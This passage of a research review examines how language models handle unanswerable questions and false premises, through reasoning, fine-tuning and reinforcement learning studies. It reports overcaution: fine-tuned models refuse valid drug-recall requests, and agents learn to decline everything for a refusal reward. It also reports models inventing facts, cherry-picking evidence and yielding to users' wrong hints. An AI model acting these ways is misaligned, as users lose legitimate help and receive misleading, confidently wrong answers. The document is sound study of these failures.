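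The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Because each pair shared an original model, differences in size or initial training could not explain the results. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training is meant to improve. In one test, the researchers deleted everything in a problem except the final question, and s1.1 often invented the missing details and solved the problem it had made up.

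A model can learn to answer unsolvable problems at length instead of abstaining by imitating another model, without being rewarded for it directly. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 50 of DeepSeek R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The small model then wrote much longer replies and abstained less often when school mathematics problems were missing information. R1 had abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so in nearly all of the 50 examples it failed to abstain. The experiment shows how easily this habit spreads, but doesn't prove that every set of reasoning examples would have the same effect.

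In September 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found the same pattern in more models. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did worse at abstaining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was.

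### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

Reasoning models might abstain less because they fail to spot the fault. Their written reasoning suggests that they often do spot it.

Fan and colleagues made unsolvable problems in three ways. They wrote formulas with undefined variables (such as "What is the value of ln(a+b)?"), attached questions to the wrong stories, and removed a necessary number from ordinary problems. For example, they removed the length of a sprint from a school mathematics problem in which James runs three sprints three times a week.

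Reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much on problems with missing information as on solvable ones. DeepSeek R1 averaged 3,246 tokens (words or word fragments) on school problems with a missing number and 1,226 on the complete versions. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, averaged about 200 on both. Writing more did not generally make models more likely to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the incomplete problems and R1 on 16.5%. When asked only "What is the value of a?", R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

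The researchers then had GPT-4o mark whether each reasoning step expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of cases, on average by its second step, and s1.1 did so in all of them. Yet s1.1 abstained in only 16% of its final replies. Between the first doubt and the final reply, the models reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant and tried out assumptions. On average, s1.1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" 85 times in a response to an incomplete problem, compared with eight times for a complete one.

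Some of this doubt is probably habit. In AbstentionBench, counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions also made models appear to abstain more often on sound questions. This was especially true of s1, which had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. But habit alone doesn't explain why s1.1 used these words so much more often when information was missing.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models 1,000 unsolvable mathematics problems and looked for signs, both inside the models and in their text, that the models recognized the problems as unsolvable. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On the hardest set, the models abstained only 17% to 54% of the time. When they failed to abstain, they either invented a missing detail, such as a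 handling charge of $9.99, and produced an answer, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

To test whether the models had recognised the fault while reasoning, the researchers interrupted them at various points and demanded an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that never finished, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. Since a model might give that answer by chance, the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. This request reveals that the problem is unanswerable, but the model still has to find what is missing.

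In a second test, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the numbers a model computes while it reasons. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models. It became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, so it may partly have been detecting doubts the model had already written down. Either way, the information was available before the final answer, and the model did not act on it.

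The researchers also used this internal signal to steer the models, monitoring it during reasoning and encouraging the model to abstain when a problem looked unsolvable. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama then abstained on 61% of the unsolvable problems, up from 17%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only about one point. If the model had been unable to tell the two kinds of problem apart, its accuracy on the solvable ones should have fallen much more.

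People stop more readily than reasoning models do when a question is unanswerable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* also tested human volunteers, 83 of whom passed its attention checks. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they abstained more accurately than every reasoning model. The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, so most of the rest was unnecessary.

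### Reasoning about false claims

The results are better when the model has to dispute a false premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims. Most came from a game in which players write deceptive claims based on Wikipedia, and the rest were health claims and scientific claims that experts had checked. Some were true, some false and a few mixed.

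The researchers put each claim into five requests that assumed it with increasing strength. For the claim that garlic cures colds, for example, the first request would ask neutrally whether it does, the second would suggest that the user thinks so, and the third would take it for granted and mention evidence. The fourth would ask for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth would demand one with citations. The researchers used a language model to classify each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral. A reply was correct if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one.

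The table compares each model with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, and with reasoning on. The figures are averages over the five strengths.

| Model | False claims disputed | True claims supported | Neutral on mixed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% → 58% | 64% → 75% | 26% → 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% → 67% | 77% → 70% | 7% → 9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% → 66% | 80% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
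| GPT-5 Mini | 63% → 68% | 74% → 74% | 22% → 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 70% → 83% | 19% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 74% | 87% → 86% | 4% → 4% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but models with reasoning still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, either agreeing with them or staying neutral. Strong wording also made these models less likely to challenge a false claim. When the user demanded an article with citations, they failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims.

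Disputing more false claims does not always mean better judgement. When Qwen 3 8B reasoned, the share of false claims it disputed rose by 12 points, but the share of true claims it supported fell by 7, so part of the change was a general shift towards disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved mainly by supporting more true claims. GPT-OSS 20B is the only model in the table that improved greatly on both true and false claims, and it started from the lowest score.

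Sathyanathan and colleagues studied how reasoning fails by reading 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, 30 for each model at each of the four strengths above neutral. In 57% of the cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 82% of those, it made small errors as it gathered supporting evidence, and later steps built on them until it reached a coherent, confident but wrong conclusion. In 43% of all cases, the model selected supportive facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them. It invented evidence in about 12% of cases, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

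The researchers call the selective cases deceptive, which may be too strong for the two kinds of writing request. A user who asks for an article supporting a claim has asked for a one-sided text, so leaving out contrary evidence partly follows the instruction, though inventing evidence is harder to excuse. These percentages come from equal samples at each strength, so they don't show how common each error is among all the models' failures.

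Feng and colleagues likewise found that reasoning usually helps models resist a wrong suggestion, but that it can also make the failure harder to notice. When asked to reason first, Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned 21% of its correct answers for the professor's suggestion, down from 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. It abandoned 17% of its correct answers for the user's suggestion when it reasoned, compared with 8% when it answered directly. When models did adopt a wrong suggestion, their reasoning sometimes contained miscalculations or invented facts that made the answer look justified, so readers would have little reason to suspect that the model had started from the user's hint.

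Extra reasoning helps little if the model never examines the numbers in a source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and a Qwen model judge sources. All four trusted a source more when the description of its methods sounded professional. But they trusted a source with impossible statistics about as much as one with valid statistics, whether or not they reasoned first.

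### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning may mainly make models more decisive, which would explain these findings. Sathyanathan and colleagues observed fewer neutral replies with reasoning switched on. Decisiveness helps when a claim is false, because the model should reject it, and reasoning also gives the model a chance to recall the fact that refutes the claim. But when a necessary fact is missing, the model should stop, and if it gives a definite answer anyway, it has to make something up. The same tendency may explain why thinking modes did not reliably raise scores on BullshitBench.

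*DeclineCraft* is a more direct test because it distinguishes between answering "I don't know" and rejecting the question's premise. One question asks how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides. The item is real, but it appeared on the wiki only after the models' search material ended, so a model with no information about it should answer that it doesn't know. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, instead answered that the item didn't exist in the game and would therefore provide zero points.

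Thakur and colleagues switched thinking on and off in 13 models. Without a search tool, thinking reduced correct admissions of ignorance by 14 points on average. The drop was significant in eight models, and no model improved significantly. In place of the lost admissions, the models most often denied that the item existed. When the researchers tried a scoring rule that accepted any objection to the premise, their findings on thinking no longer held, because the rule hid this change. Thinking therefore led these models to challenge more premises, but they were true premises that the models couldn't check. When the models could search the older wiki, the effect of thinking varied by model.

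Reasoning does not have to make abstention worse. In the missing-premise study of 2025, OpenAI's o1 abstained on 56% of the incomplete school problems, more than any ordinary model tested. AbstentionBench found mixed results when it varied how much o1 reasoned. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy but left its abstention the same or worse. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to explain the difference. The harm seems to depend on how developers train a model to reason, as the evidence from Tülu also suggests.

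Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the best available. Fan and colleagues and AbstentionBench tested reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, such as o1, DeepSeek R1 and smaller models that imitate them. Liu and colleagues added Qwen 3, and Sathyanathan and colleagues' results are for models as of December 2025. The comparisons from September and October 2026 include newer open models, but none of these studies switched reasoning on and off in the strongest models of late 2026.

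Newer models do better on some questions with false premises. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, GPT-4o Mini scored 7% on such questions, while two newer Claude models scored 100%. But across the 27 models in *DeclineCraft*, release date had no significant correlation with how often a model correctly said that it lacked the answer.

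## Can fine-tuning on examples teach models to reject false premises?

If a model knows enough to reject a false premise but goes along with it anyway, developers can fine-tune it on examples of better replies. A few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to reject false premises like those in the examples. Stopping it from also rejecting sound requests is harder, and there is little evidence so far that the training carries over to different kinds of mistake.

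### The basic recipe

The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning, in four steps:

1. Collect requests with false premises. People can write them one at a time, or a program can insert names into a template.
2. Write a response to each request that names the false premise and corrects it. If the request is to list some software that Edison developed, the response could explain that Edison was an inventor who died before there was any software.
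3. Add sound questions with ordinary answers.
4. Fine-tune the model on the whole collection, then test it on requests it has not seen, both faulty and sound.

Hu and colleagues followed all four steps in 2023 with FalseQA. A later study of drug names left out the third step, and its results suggest why that step matters.

### FalseQA

Twenty people wrote FalseQA's 2,365 false-premise questions. Hu and colleagues gave them words such as "tennis" and "software" for inspiration and asked them to spread their questions over eight kinds of error. These included impossible actions ("How far can a fish walk on the street?"), events that never happened, and items beyond the end of a list ("What is the 50th largest province in China?"). For each question, the writer also explained the mistake and answered a matching question without a false premise. The researchers used 1,187 of these question pairs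 for training and kept 687 for the final test.

The mistakes are deliberately obvious. Hu and colleagues believed that models already had the knowledge to reject such questions and only needed training to use it. In a pilot experiment, they asked several large models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 answered that they are, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it answered no.

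The published examples only partly support this explanation. They cover just five questions. When asked directly whether Edison had developed any software, three of the five untrained models answered yes. Macaw, the question-answering model that later gave the best results, initially answered that tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine how many of the remaining failures came from missing knowledge.

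*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides more direct evidence by examining the internal computation of a model called Minerva-7B. For each of 25 facts, it tested the model on a matching falsehood in five wordings. The model answered incorrectly in 29 of the 125 cases, and 18 of those errors came from the wording that presupposed the falsehood. In 25 of the 29 errors, the correct word was among the ten highest-ranked candidates at an intermediate stage of the computation, but it ranked first in only five. The right information was therefore often present in the model but not strongly favoured.

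In the main FalseQA experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Macaw to begin each reply with "tricky question" or "true question" and then give an explanation or an answer. The label is only two words of a longer reply, so they added a separate term to the training objective that rewarded predicting the label correctly.

Before training, the largest version of Macaw, with 11 billion parameters, flagged about 9% of the false-premise questions. After training on all 1,187 pairs, it flagged 89% of them and labelled 87% of all test questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Training on only 256 pairs gave 79%. A smaller model, OPT-2.7B, reached 75% with the full training set.

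A correct label did not guarantee a correct explanation. One test question was about whether a spider's shell helps it breathe. Macaw labelled this a tricky question, but its explanation, "A spider's shell is not helpful to its breath", still implies that spiders have shells.

Instructions without examples worked badly. When researchers told a version of GPT-3 to point out tricky questions, it flagged 98.5% of the false-premise questions, but only 53.2% of its labels were correct overall. Half the test questions were sound, so it must have flagged about 92% of those too. Adding four pairs of example questions to the prompt raised its accuracy to 76%.

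### Why training needs ordinary questions

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can damage abilities a model already has, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After training on FalseQA, Macaw began calling ordinary school science questions tricky, and its answers to them got worse.

Hu and colleagues reduced the damage with a technique called data replay, adding a small batch of science questions with normal answers at each training step. They reused each batch for 30 steps, so the model saw only 20 different science questions in the smaller experiment and 80 in the larger one. The table shows the results for the 11-billion-parameter Macaw. Answer quality, scored from 0 to 100, measures how much the model's wording overlaps with that of reference answers.

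| Training | False premises caught | Science questions wrongly called tricky | Answer quality on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0% | 55 |
| 256 pairs | 81% | 24% | 24 |
| 256 pairs, with replay | 72% | 2% | 30 |
| 1,187 pairs | 89% | 13% | 32 |
| 1,187 pairs, with replay | 86% | 1% | 49 |

With the full training set, replay nearly eliminated the false alarms on science questions and made the model only slightly worse at catching false premises, but answer quality did not fully recover. The drop in detection was larger with 256 pairs, where replay reduced the share of false premises the model caught by nine percentage points.

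Replay was necessary even though the training data already contained a sound version of every false-premise question. These matched questions teach the model to distinguish between two similar sentences, but they share the short, quirky style of the rest of FalseQA, so they do not show the model what ordinary questions look like. A low error rate on one kind of sound question therefore does not mean a low rate on the other. Even with replay, the published scores imply that Macaw wrongly flagged about 12% of the matched sound questions in the test set, compared with 1.4% of the science questions.

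Macaw rejected six science questions in all three repetitions of the experiment, even with replay. Hu and colleagues argue that a person might reasonably reject them too. That is plausible for a question that assumes volcanoes are constructive, but much less so for "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?", which Macaw rejected by stating that the fourth planet is the Moon.

FalseQA showed that fine-tuning on examples could teach models to reject false premises, but the results depend on the data. In a 2026 retest by Wang and colleagues, for example, a Qwen model trained on Cancer-Myth's false-premise questions rejected every cancer question without a false premise. In 2023, Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT already handled questions like FalseQA's well, though OpenAI had not published the training data that might explain why.

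### Two names for one drug

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, studied the false premise that a drug's brand name and generic name refer to different drugs. Tylenol, for instance, is a brand of acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Britain), so it makes little sense to ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Models clearly had the knowledge to detect this, since the researchers' earlier work had found that the models they tested could match such names almost perfectly.

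In the main experiment, a user told the model that a brand-name drug had been found to have new side effects and asked for a persuasive letter advising people to take the generic version instead. The researchers repeated this for 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each response on whether it complied and whether it explained the flaw in the request. Its grades matched those of human reviewers on 49 of 50 sample responses.

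GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases, and Llama 3 8B wrote it in 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but still only 21 of the 50.

These requests are less illogical than Chen and colleagues suggest. A brand-name drug and its generic version have the same active ingredient, but they can differ in other ingredients and come from different factories, so a contaminated batch could make one unsafe and not the other. But a model that can match the two names should at least mention that they refer to the same drug before telling patients to switch, and the GPT models never did.

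Chen and colleagues then added hints to the prompt. When one hint explicitly allowed the model to reject the request, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31, but the Llama models hardly changed. Another hint told the model to recall how the brand and generic names were related before responding. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama 3 70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini rejected 31.

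Llama 3 8B, the smallest Llama model, reacted differently. Given both hints, it rejected 33 requests without identifying the flaw, compared with one when given no hints. Permission to refuse made it refuse more often, but usually without telling the user what was wrong with the request.

The results for the larger models suggest that they had the relevant knowledge but were not using it. But Chen and colleagues point out that the recall hint is hard to use in practice, because someone has to know in advance which fact will expose the mistake. A developer could add a reminder about drug names to a pharmacy assistant, but could not write one for every false premise users might bring up.

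### Fine-tuning on 300 examples

Fine-tuning can teach a model to respond as if the prompt included the hints. Chen and colleagues collected responses from GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to prompts with both hints, then removed the hints and paired each response with the original request. Each of the three models responded to requests about 50 drugs in both directions of substitution (brand to generic and generic to brand), which produced 300 training examples. Chen and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. Training the Llama model took less than an hour and would cost under $10 on rented computers.

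The paper describes all 300 examples as clear rejections, but GPT-4o-mini had rejected only 62% of the generic-to-brand requests when given both hints, and 300 is the total before discarding any responses. Either the researchers replaced some of GPT-4o-mini's responses, or some of the examples were not clear rejections.

They tested the trained models, without hints, on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

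| Model | Rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before training | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 99% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues report similar improvements on pairs of names for singers and other performers, writers (such as a real name and a pen name), and places.

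All these test requests were faulty, so the rejection rate alone is weak evidence that the models were checking premises. The share of rejections with the right reason is more informative, because the model has to say that the two names refer to the same thing. GPT-4o-mini still improved by 74 percentage points on this measure. But about a fifth of its rejections did not identify the flaw, leaving the user with the same mistaken belief.

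### Rejecting valid requests

Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning "did not lead to over-rejection". They tested this with 20 valid requests: ten based on real drug safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration, five on real government announcements and five on hypothetical cancellations of events. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of these requests and Llama 3 8B with 12, so the models turned down 25% and 40% of requests they should have fulfilled. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that both models rejected requests more often than they had before training.

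The researchers defend the refusals on the grounds that the models always explained them, saying that the request might be unrealistic. This is better than refusing without a reason, because the user can reply that the recall is real. But it is still over-correction, and here it could delay a genuine safety warning. The refusals also suggest that the models confused claims they could not verify with false ones. A model may have no record of a recent drug recall, and nothing in its training examples would have taught it to accept the user's word or to write the letter on the condition that the recall is real.

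Twenty requests are too few to measure the problem precisely. If they were a random sample of valid requests, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini and from 22% to 61% for Llama 3 8B. Even the lower ends of these ranges would be troublesome in a product that many people use. Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in the unrelated RPCBench study. They gave eleven models 400 valid requests each, and matched every request with a faulty version that differed only in the premise. The models wrongly challenged 24 of the 4,400 valid requests, or 0.55%. The rates are not directly comparable, because nobody had fine-tuned those models to reject particular requests and the subject was product recommendations. But a matched test of that size on the drug requests would have shown much more clearly how often the training caused the models to reject valid requests.

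The drug study's other evidence that training did no harm is that scores barely changed on ten general benchmarks, including medical licensing exams. These results show that the models kept their knowledge, but not that they still respond properly to valid requests for safety warnings, because exam questions look nothing like requests to warn the public about a product. Over-correction is most likely on valid requests that resemble the faulty training examples, and the 20 valid requests were much closer to those examples than the exam questions were.

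A likely cause is that the training data contained no sound requests similar to the illogical ones. All 300 examples paired an illogical request with a response meant to reject it. FalseQA's results suggest that adding even a few dozen sound requests might have helped, and the best ones would involve genuine recalls and sensible recommendations to switch drugs. Chen and colleagues did not test a mixture of sound and illogical requests.

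### A new skill or a familiar pattern?

The tests on performers, writers and places show that the effect of training extended beyond the names of the 50 drugs. A model trained only on medicines objected when a request treated one writer's two names as two people. To give the right reason, it generally had to use knowledge that was not in the training examples.

However, the requests in every subject contained the same kind of mistake: they treated two names for one thing as two different things. They were also similar in form. In *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the common pattern was that something is wrong with A, so people should be told to use B instead. A model could do well by learning to refuse requests of this form and say that A and B are the same.

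Even the right reasons do not entirely rule out that the models were repeating a learned phrase instead of checking the premise, because "these are the same" was the correct explanation for every faulty request in the test. A control could use the same wording with two drugs that really are different, to see whether the models still claim they are identical. The valid recalls provide some evidence against such a habit, since the models fulfilled most of them and gave a different reason when they refused. But there were only ten valid recalls, and they were not matched to the faulty requests.

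The training would have to transfer to other kinds of error to be useful as a general defence against false premises. A model trained on drug names would need to detect, for example, that Zuckerberg did not start Google, or that a patient is wrong to think a cancer is untreatable, and neither mistake involves two names for one thing. FalseQA covers a wider range of errors, but its training and test questions came from the same writers and the same eight categories, so it does not test this kind of transfer either. A stronger experiment would leave a whole category, such as events that never happened, out of training and then test the model on faulty and sound questions from that category.

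## Can reinforcement learning teach models to say a problem is faulty?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to say that a problem is faulty if saying so earns a reward. In one experiment, researchers made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable, and three of four models went from almost never declining such problems to declining most of them. Teaching a model to decline only when it should is harder, because the same reward can also encourage it to give up on sound but difficult problems.

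### When declining pays

As long as only correct answers score, a model never gains by declining instead of guessing.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used a reward that also gives credit for declining to answer unanswerable problems. On an answerable problem, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" scores 1 and any other reply scores 0.

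This reward implies a rule for when to decline. Let *u* be the chance that the problem is unanswerable, and *c* the chance that the model would answer correctly if it is answerable. Answering scores (1 − *u*)*c* on average, and declining scores *u*. Declining pays when

*u* > (1 − *u*)*c*, which is the same as *u* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If the model would solve a sound version of the problem 80% of the time, it should decline when the chance of a fault exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. If it would succeed only 20% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. A problem this hard with a 20% chance of being faulty is probably sound, but declining scores 0.20 on average, while answering scores 0.16.

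The reward encourages needless refusals on hard but sound problems. A model that would probably get the answer wrong loses little by declining, because a wrong answer and a needless refusal both score 0. "I don't know" may still be more honest than a wrong answer, but it leaves the user unsure whether the problem is faulty or the model just couldn't solve it.

The mix of training problems also matters. For a model that cannot tell faulty problems from sound ones, *u* is the share of faulty problems in the training data. If that share is 10%, declining everything scores higher than answering everything only if the model solves fewer than 11% of the sound problems. At 30%, the threshold rises to 43%. At 50%, declining everything scores at least as well as answering everything, however good the model is.

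*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* argues that right-or-wrong rewards turn models into "good test-takers". It instead trains a model to estimate its chance of being correct and to abstain when that chance falls below a threshold the user has chosen.

### The hallucination tax

To make faulty problems, Song and colleagues started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told OpenAI's o3-mini to make each one unanswerable in whichever of five ways suited it best, or to leave it alone if none did. The model could:

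- delete a necessary fact, such as the length of a charity race in which sponsors pay by the kilometre
- make a fact vague, so that "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles"
- add an unrealistic condition, such as a machine that produces 30 cans every 0 minutes
- ask about something the problem never mentions, such as Johnson's marbles when only Brittany, Alex and Jamy have any
- delete the question itself.

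The researchers call the resulting collection SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Most of its problems are missing a premise, and only those with unrealistic conditions resemble problems with false or contradictory premises. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 problems and judged that o3-mini had made 87% of them properly unanswerable. They agreed only moderately, which suggests that even experts find the faults hard to judge. o3-mini's errors also mean that training sometimes rewards a model for declining a problem it could have solved.

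Song and colleagues trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In every question, they included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They first trained the models only on solvable problems, as developers usually do. All four models then declined unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems written by people before training and 8% after. The researchers call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

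They then replaced 10% of the original problems with SUM problems and repeated the training. The table compares models after the standard and mixed training. AMC23 is a set of 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

| Model | SUM problems declined | Human-written unanswerable problems declined | School problems solved | AMC23 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
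| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models declined most of the faulty problems and still solved nearly as many school problems as before, so they learned to tell many faulty problems from sound ones. On three other sets of solvable problems, accuracy changed by −4 to +2 points.

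On AMC23, each model lost between an eighth and a fifth of its correct answers, though Song and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. Some of this loss could be chance because the set is small, although the researchers averaged eight attempts at each problem. They reported only accuracy, so their results don't show how many of the lost answers were needless refusals. Refusals probably don't explain the whole loss. The smallest model lost ten points on AMC23 despite declining almost no unanswerable mathematics problems, and no model lost more than two points on olympiad problems that the models found even harder.

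Varying the share of SUM problems had roughly the effects that the incentive rule predicts. A 1% share made little difference. The smallest model hardly changed at 10%, but at 30% it declined to answer about 90% of unanswerable questions, while its average accuracy on solvable ones stayed at about 49%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

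### Transfer to factual questions

Song and colleagues also tested the models on 1,032 factual questions without known answers, such as where all aliens are located. After training with 10% SUM problems, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 94% of them, compared with 1% after standard training. The share rose from 9% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 1% to 70% for Llama. Because the training contained only mathematics, the researchers concluded that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

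The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because all 1,032 questions were unanswerable. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question, even easy ones, would have scored 100%. The five tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics, so the study never measured how often the models needlessly refused factual questions. Every training prompt had invited the reply "I don't know", so the models may have learned to give it whenever a question didn't look like a solvable mathematics problem.

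A later study suggests that needless refusals could be common. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used SUM problems for supervised fine-tuning, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which also includes answerable questions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained this way answered 76.7% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 85.2% for a version trained on the same number of examples by their own method, without SUM. When the prompt invited abstention, the SUM model's score fell to 68.1%, while the other's fell only to 84.0%. Copying worked examples may cause more needless refusals than Song and colleagues' method does, but the result is still a reason to measure them.

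The invitation also affects how much a model gains from being trained to abstain. Li, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of sound, incomplete and false-premise questions. When the test prompt included an invitation, the model declined to answer 72% of unanswerable questions, up from 63% before training. Without one, the share rose only from 43% to 48%. People rarely tell a chatbot that it may say "I don't know", so the smaller gain is closer to what they would see.

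Cognitive Pairwise Training never rewards abstention. Before the mathematics training, the model is trained on about 70,000 examples in which a stronger model compared two solutions to a problem and picked the more trustworthy one. This stage is meant to make the model better at judging its own reasoning. Ordinary mathematics training then reduced abstention less than it did without the comparison stage. In a small Llama model, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer fell by 7 percentage points with the stage and 17 without it. In three Qwen 3 models, that share fell by less than 2 points, if at all, with the stage and by 2 to 4 points without it.

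Even without the comparison stage, the losses in the Qwen 3 models were much smaller than the hallucination tax that Song and colleagues found. This may be partly because Song and colleagues counted only the exact reply "I don't know" in the required format, whereas AbstentionBench also accepts a reply that questions the premise or asks for clarification.

### Penalising needless refusals

A more direct remedy is to penalize needless refusals. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on SUM problems with a reward of −1 for saying "I don't know" to a sound question. A wrong answer still scored 0. On an unanswerable question, declining scored 0.3, and the model earned another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing or wrong.

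With the penalty, a model that can explain the fault does better by declining when *u*, the probability that the problem is faulty, exceeds (1 + *c*)/(2 + *c*). This threshold is 64% for a problem the model would solve 80% of the time and 55% for one it would solve 20% of the time, so even a hard problem is worth declining only if it is more likely to be faulty than sound. If the explanation would be wrong, the thresholds rise to 86% and 80%.

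Liang and colleagues also tried a smaller penalty and no penalty, and trained a version of the model without unanswerable questions. Their test covers several subjects and includes both answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Model | Sound questions answered correctly | Sound questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined | Fault correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
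| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Without a penalty, the model declined more than a third of the sound questions. With a penalty of 1, it declined about a fifth, roughly the same as before training. The untrained model had declined sound questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so training made it much better at distinguishing the two.

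Even with the penalty, teaching this small model to recognise faults substantially limited its accuracy on sound questions. The model in the last row of the table answered ten percentage points more of them correctly and declined almost none. It is a fairer comparison than the untrained model because it also benefited from training on solvable problems. Liang and colleagues say that the gains did not come at the expense of answerable questions, but that is true only compared with the untrained model.

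For a better test of transfer, the study also used a multiple-choice benchmark that the model had not trained on. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless refusals rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. The model had become better at telling which unfamiliar questions were unanswerable, but it improved far less than on the main test, which drew on the same sources as some of the training data.

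Before the reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples, many of which explained what was missing. This stage was essential for the explanations. A version that skipped it still declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but correctly explained the fault in only 8.5%. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, and without the examples this model almost never gave a correct explanation by chance. Other methods, such as GRIL, also train the model to ask the user for the missing fact.

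### When models decline everything

If a model solves almost none of the sound problems, declining everything can become the best strategy it finds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) observed this in search agents, which are models that look things up before they answer. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, an agent trained without earlier fine-tuning refused 99.9% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1, a guaranteed 0.05 is better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 5%, as it may well be for an untrained agent. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data didn't work either. An agent without earlier fine-tuning refused 52.2% of the time, while agents that had been fine-tuned first kept answering unanswerable questions.

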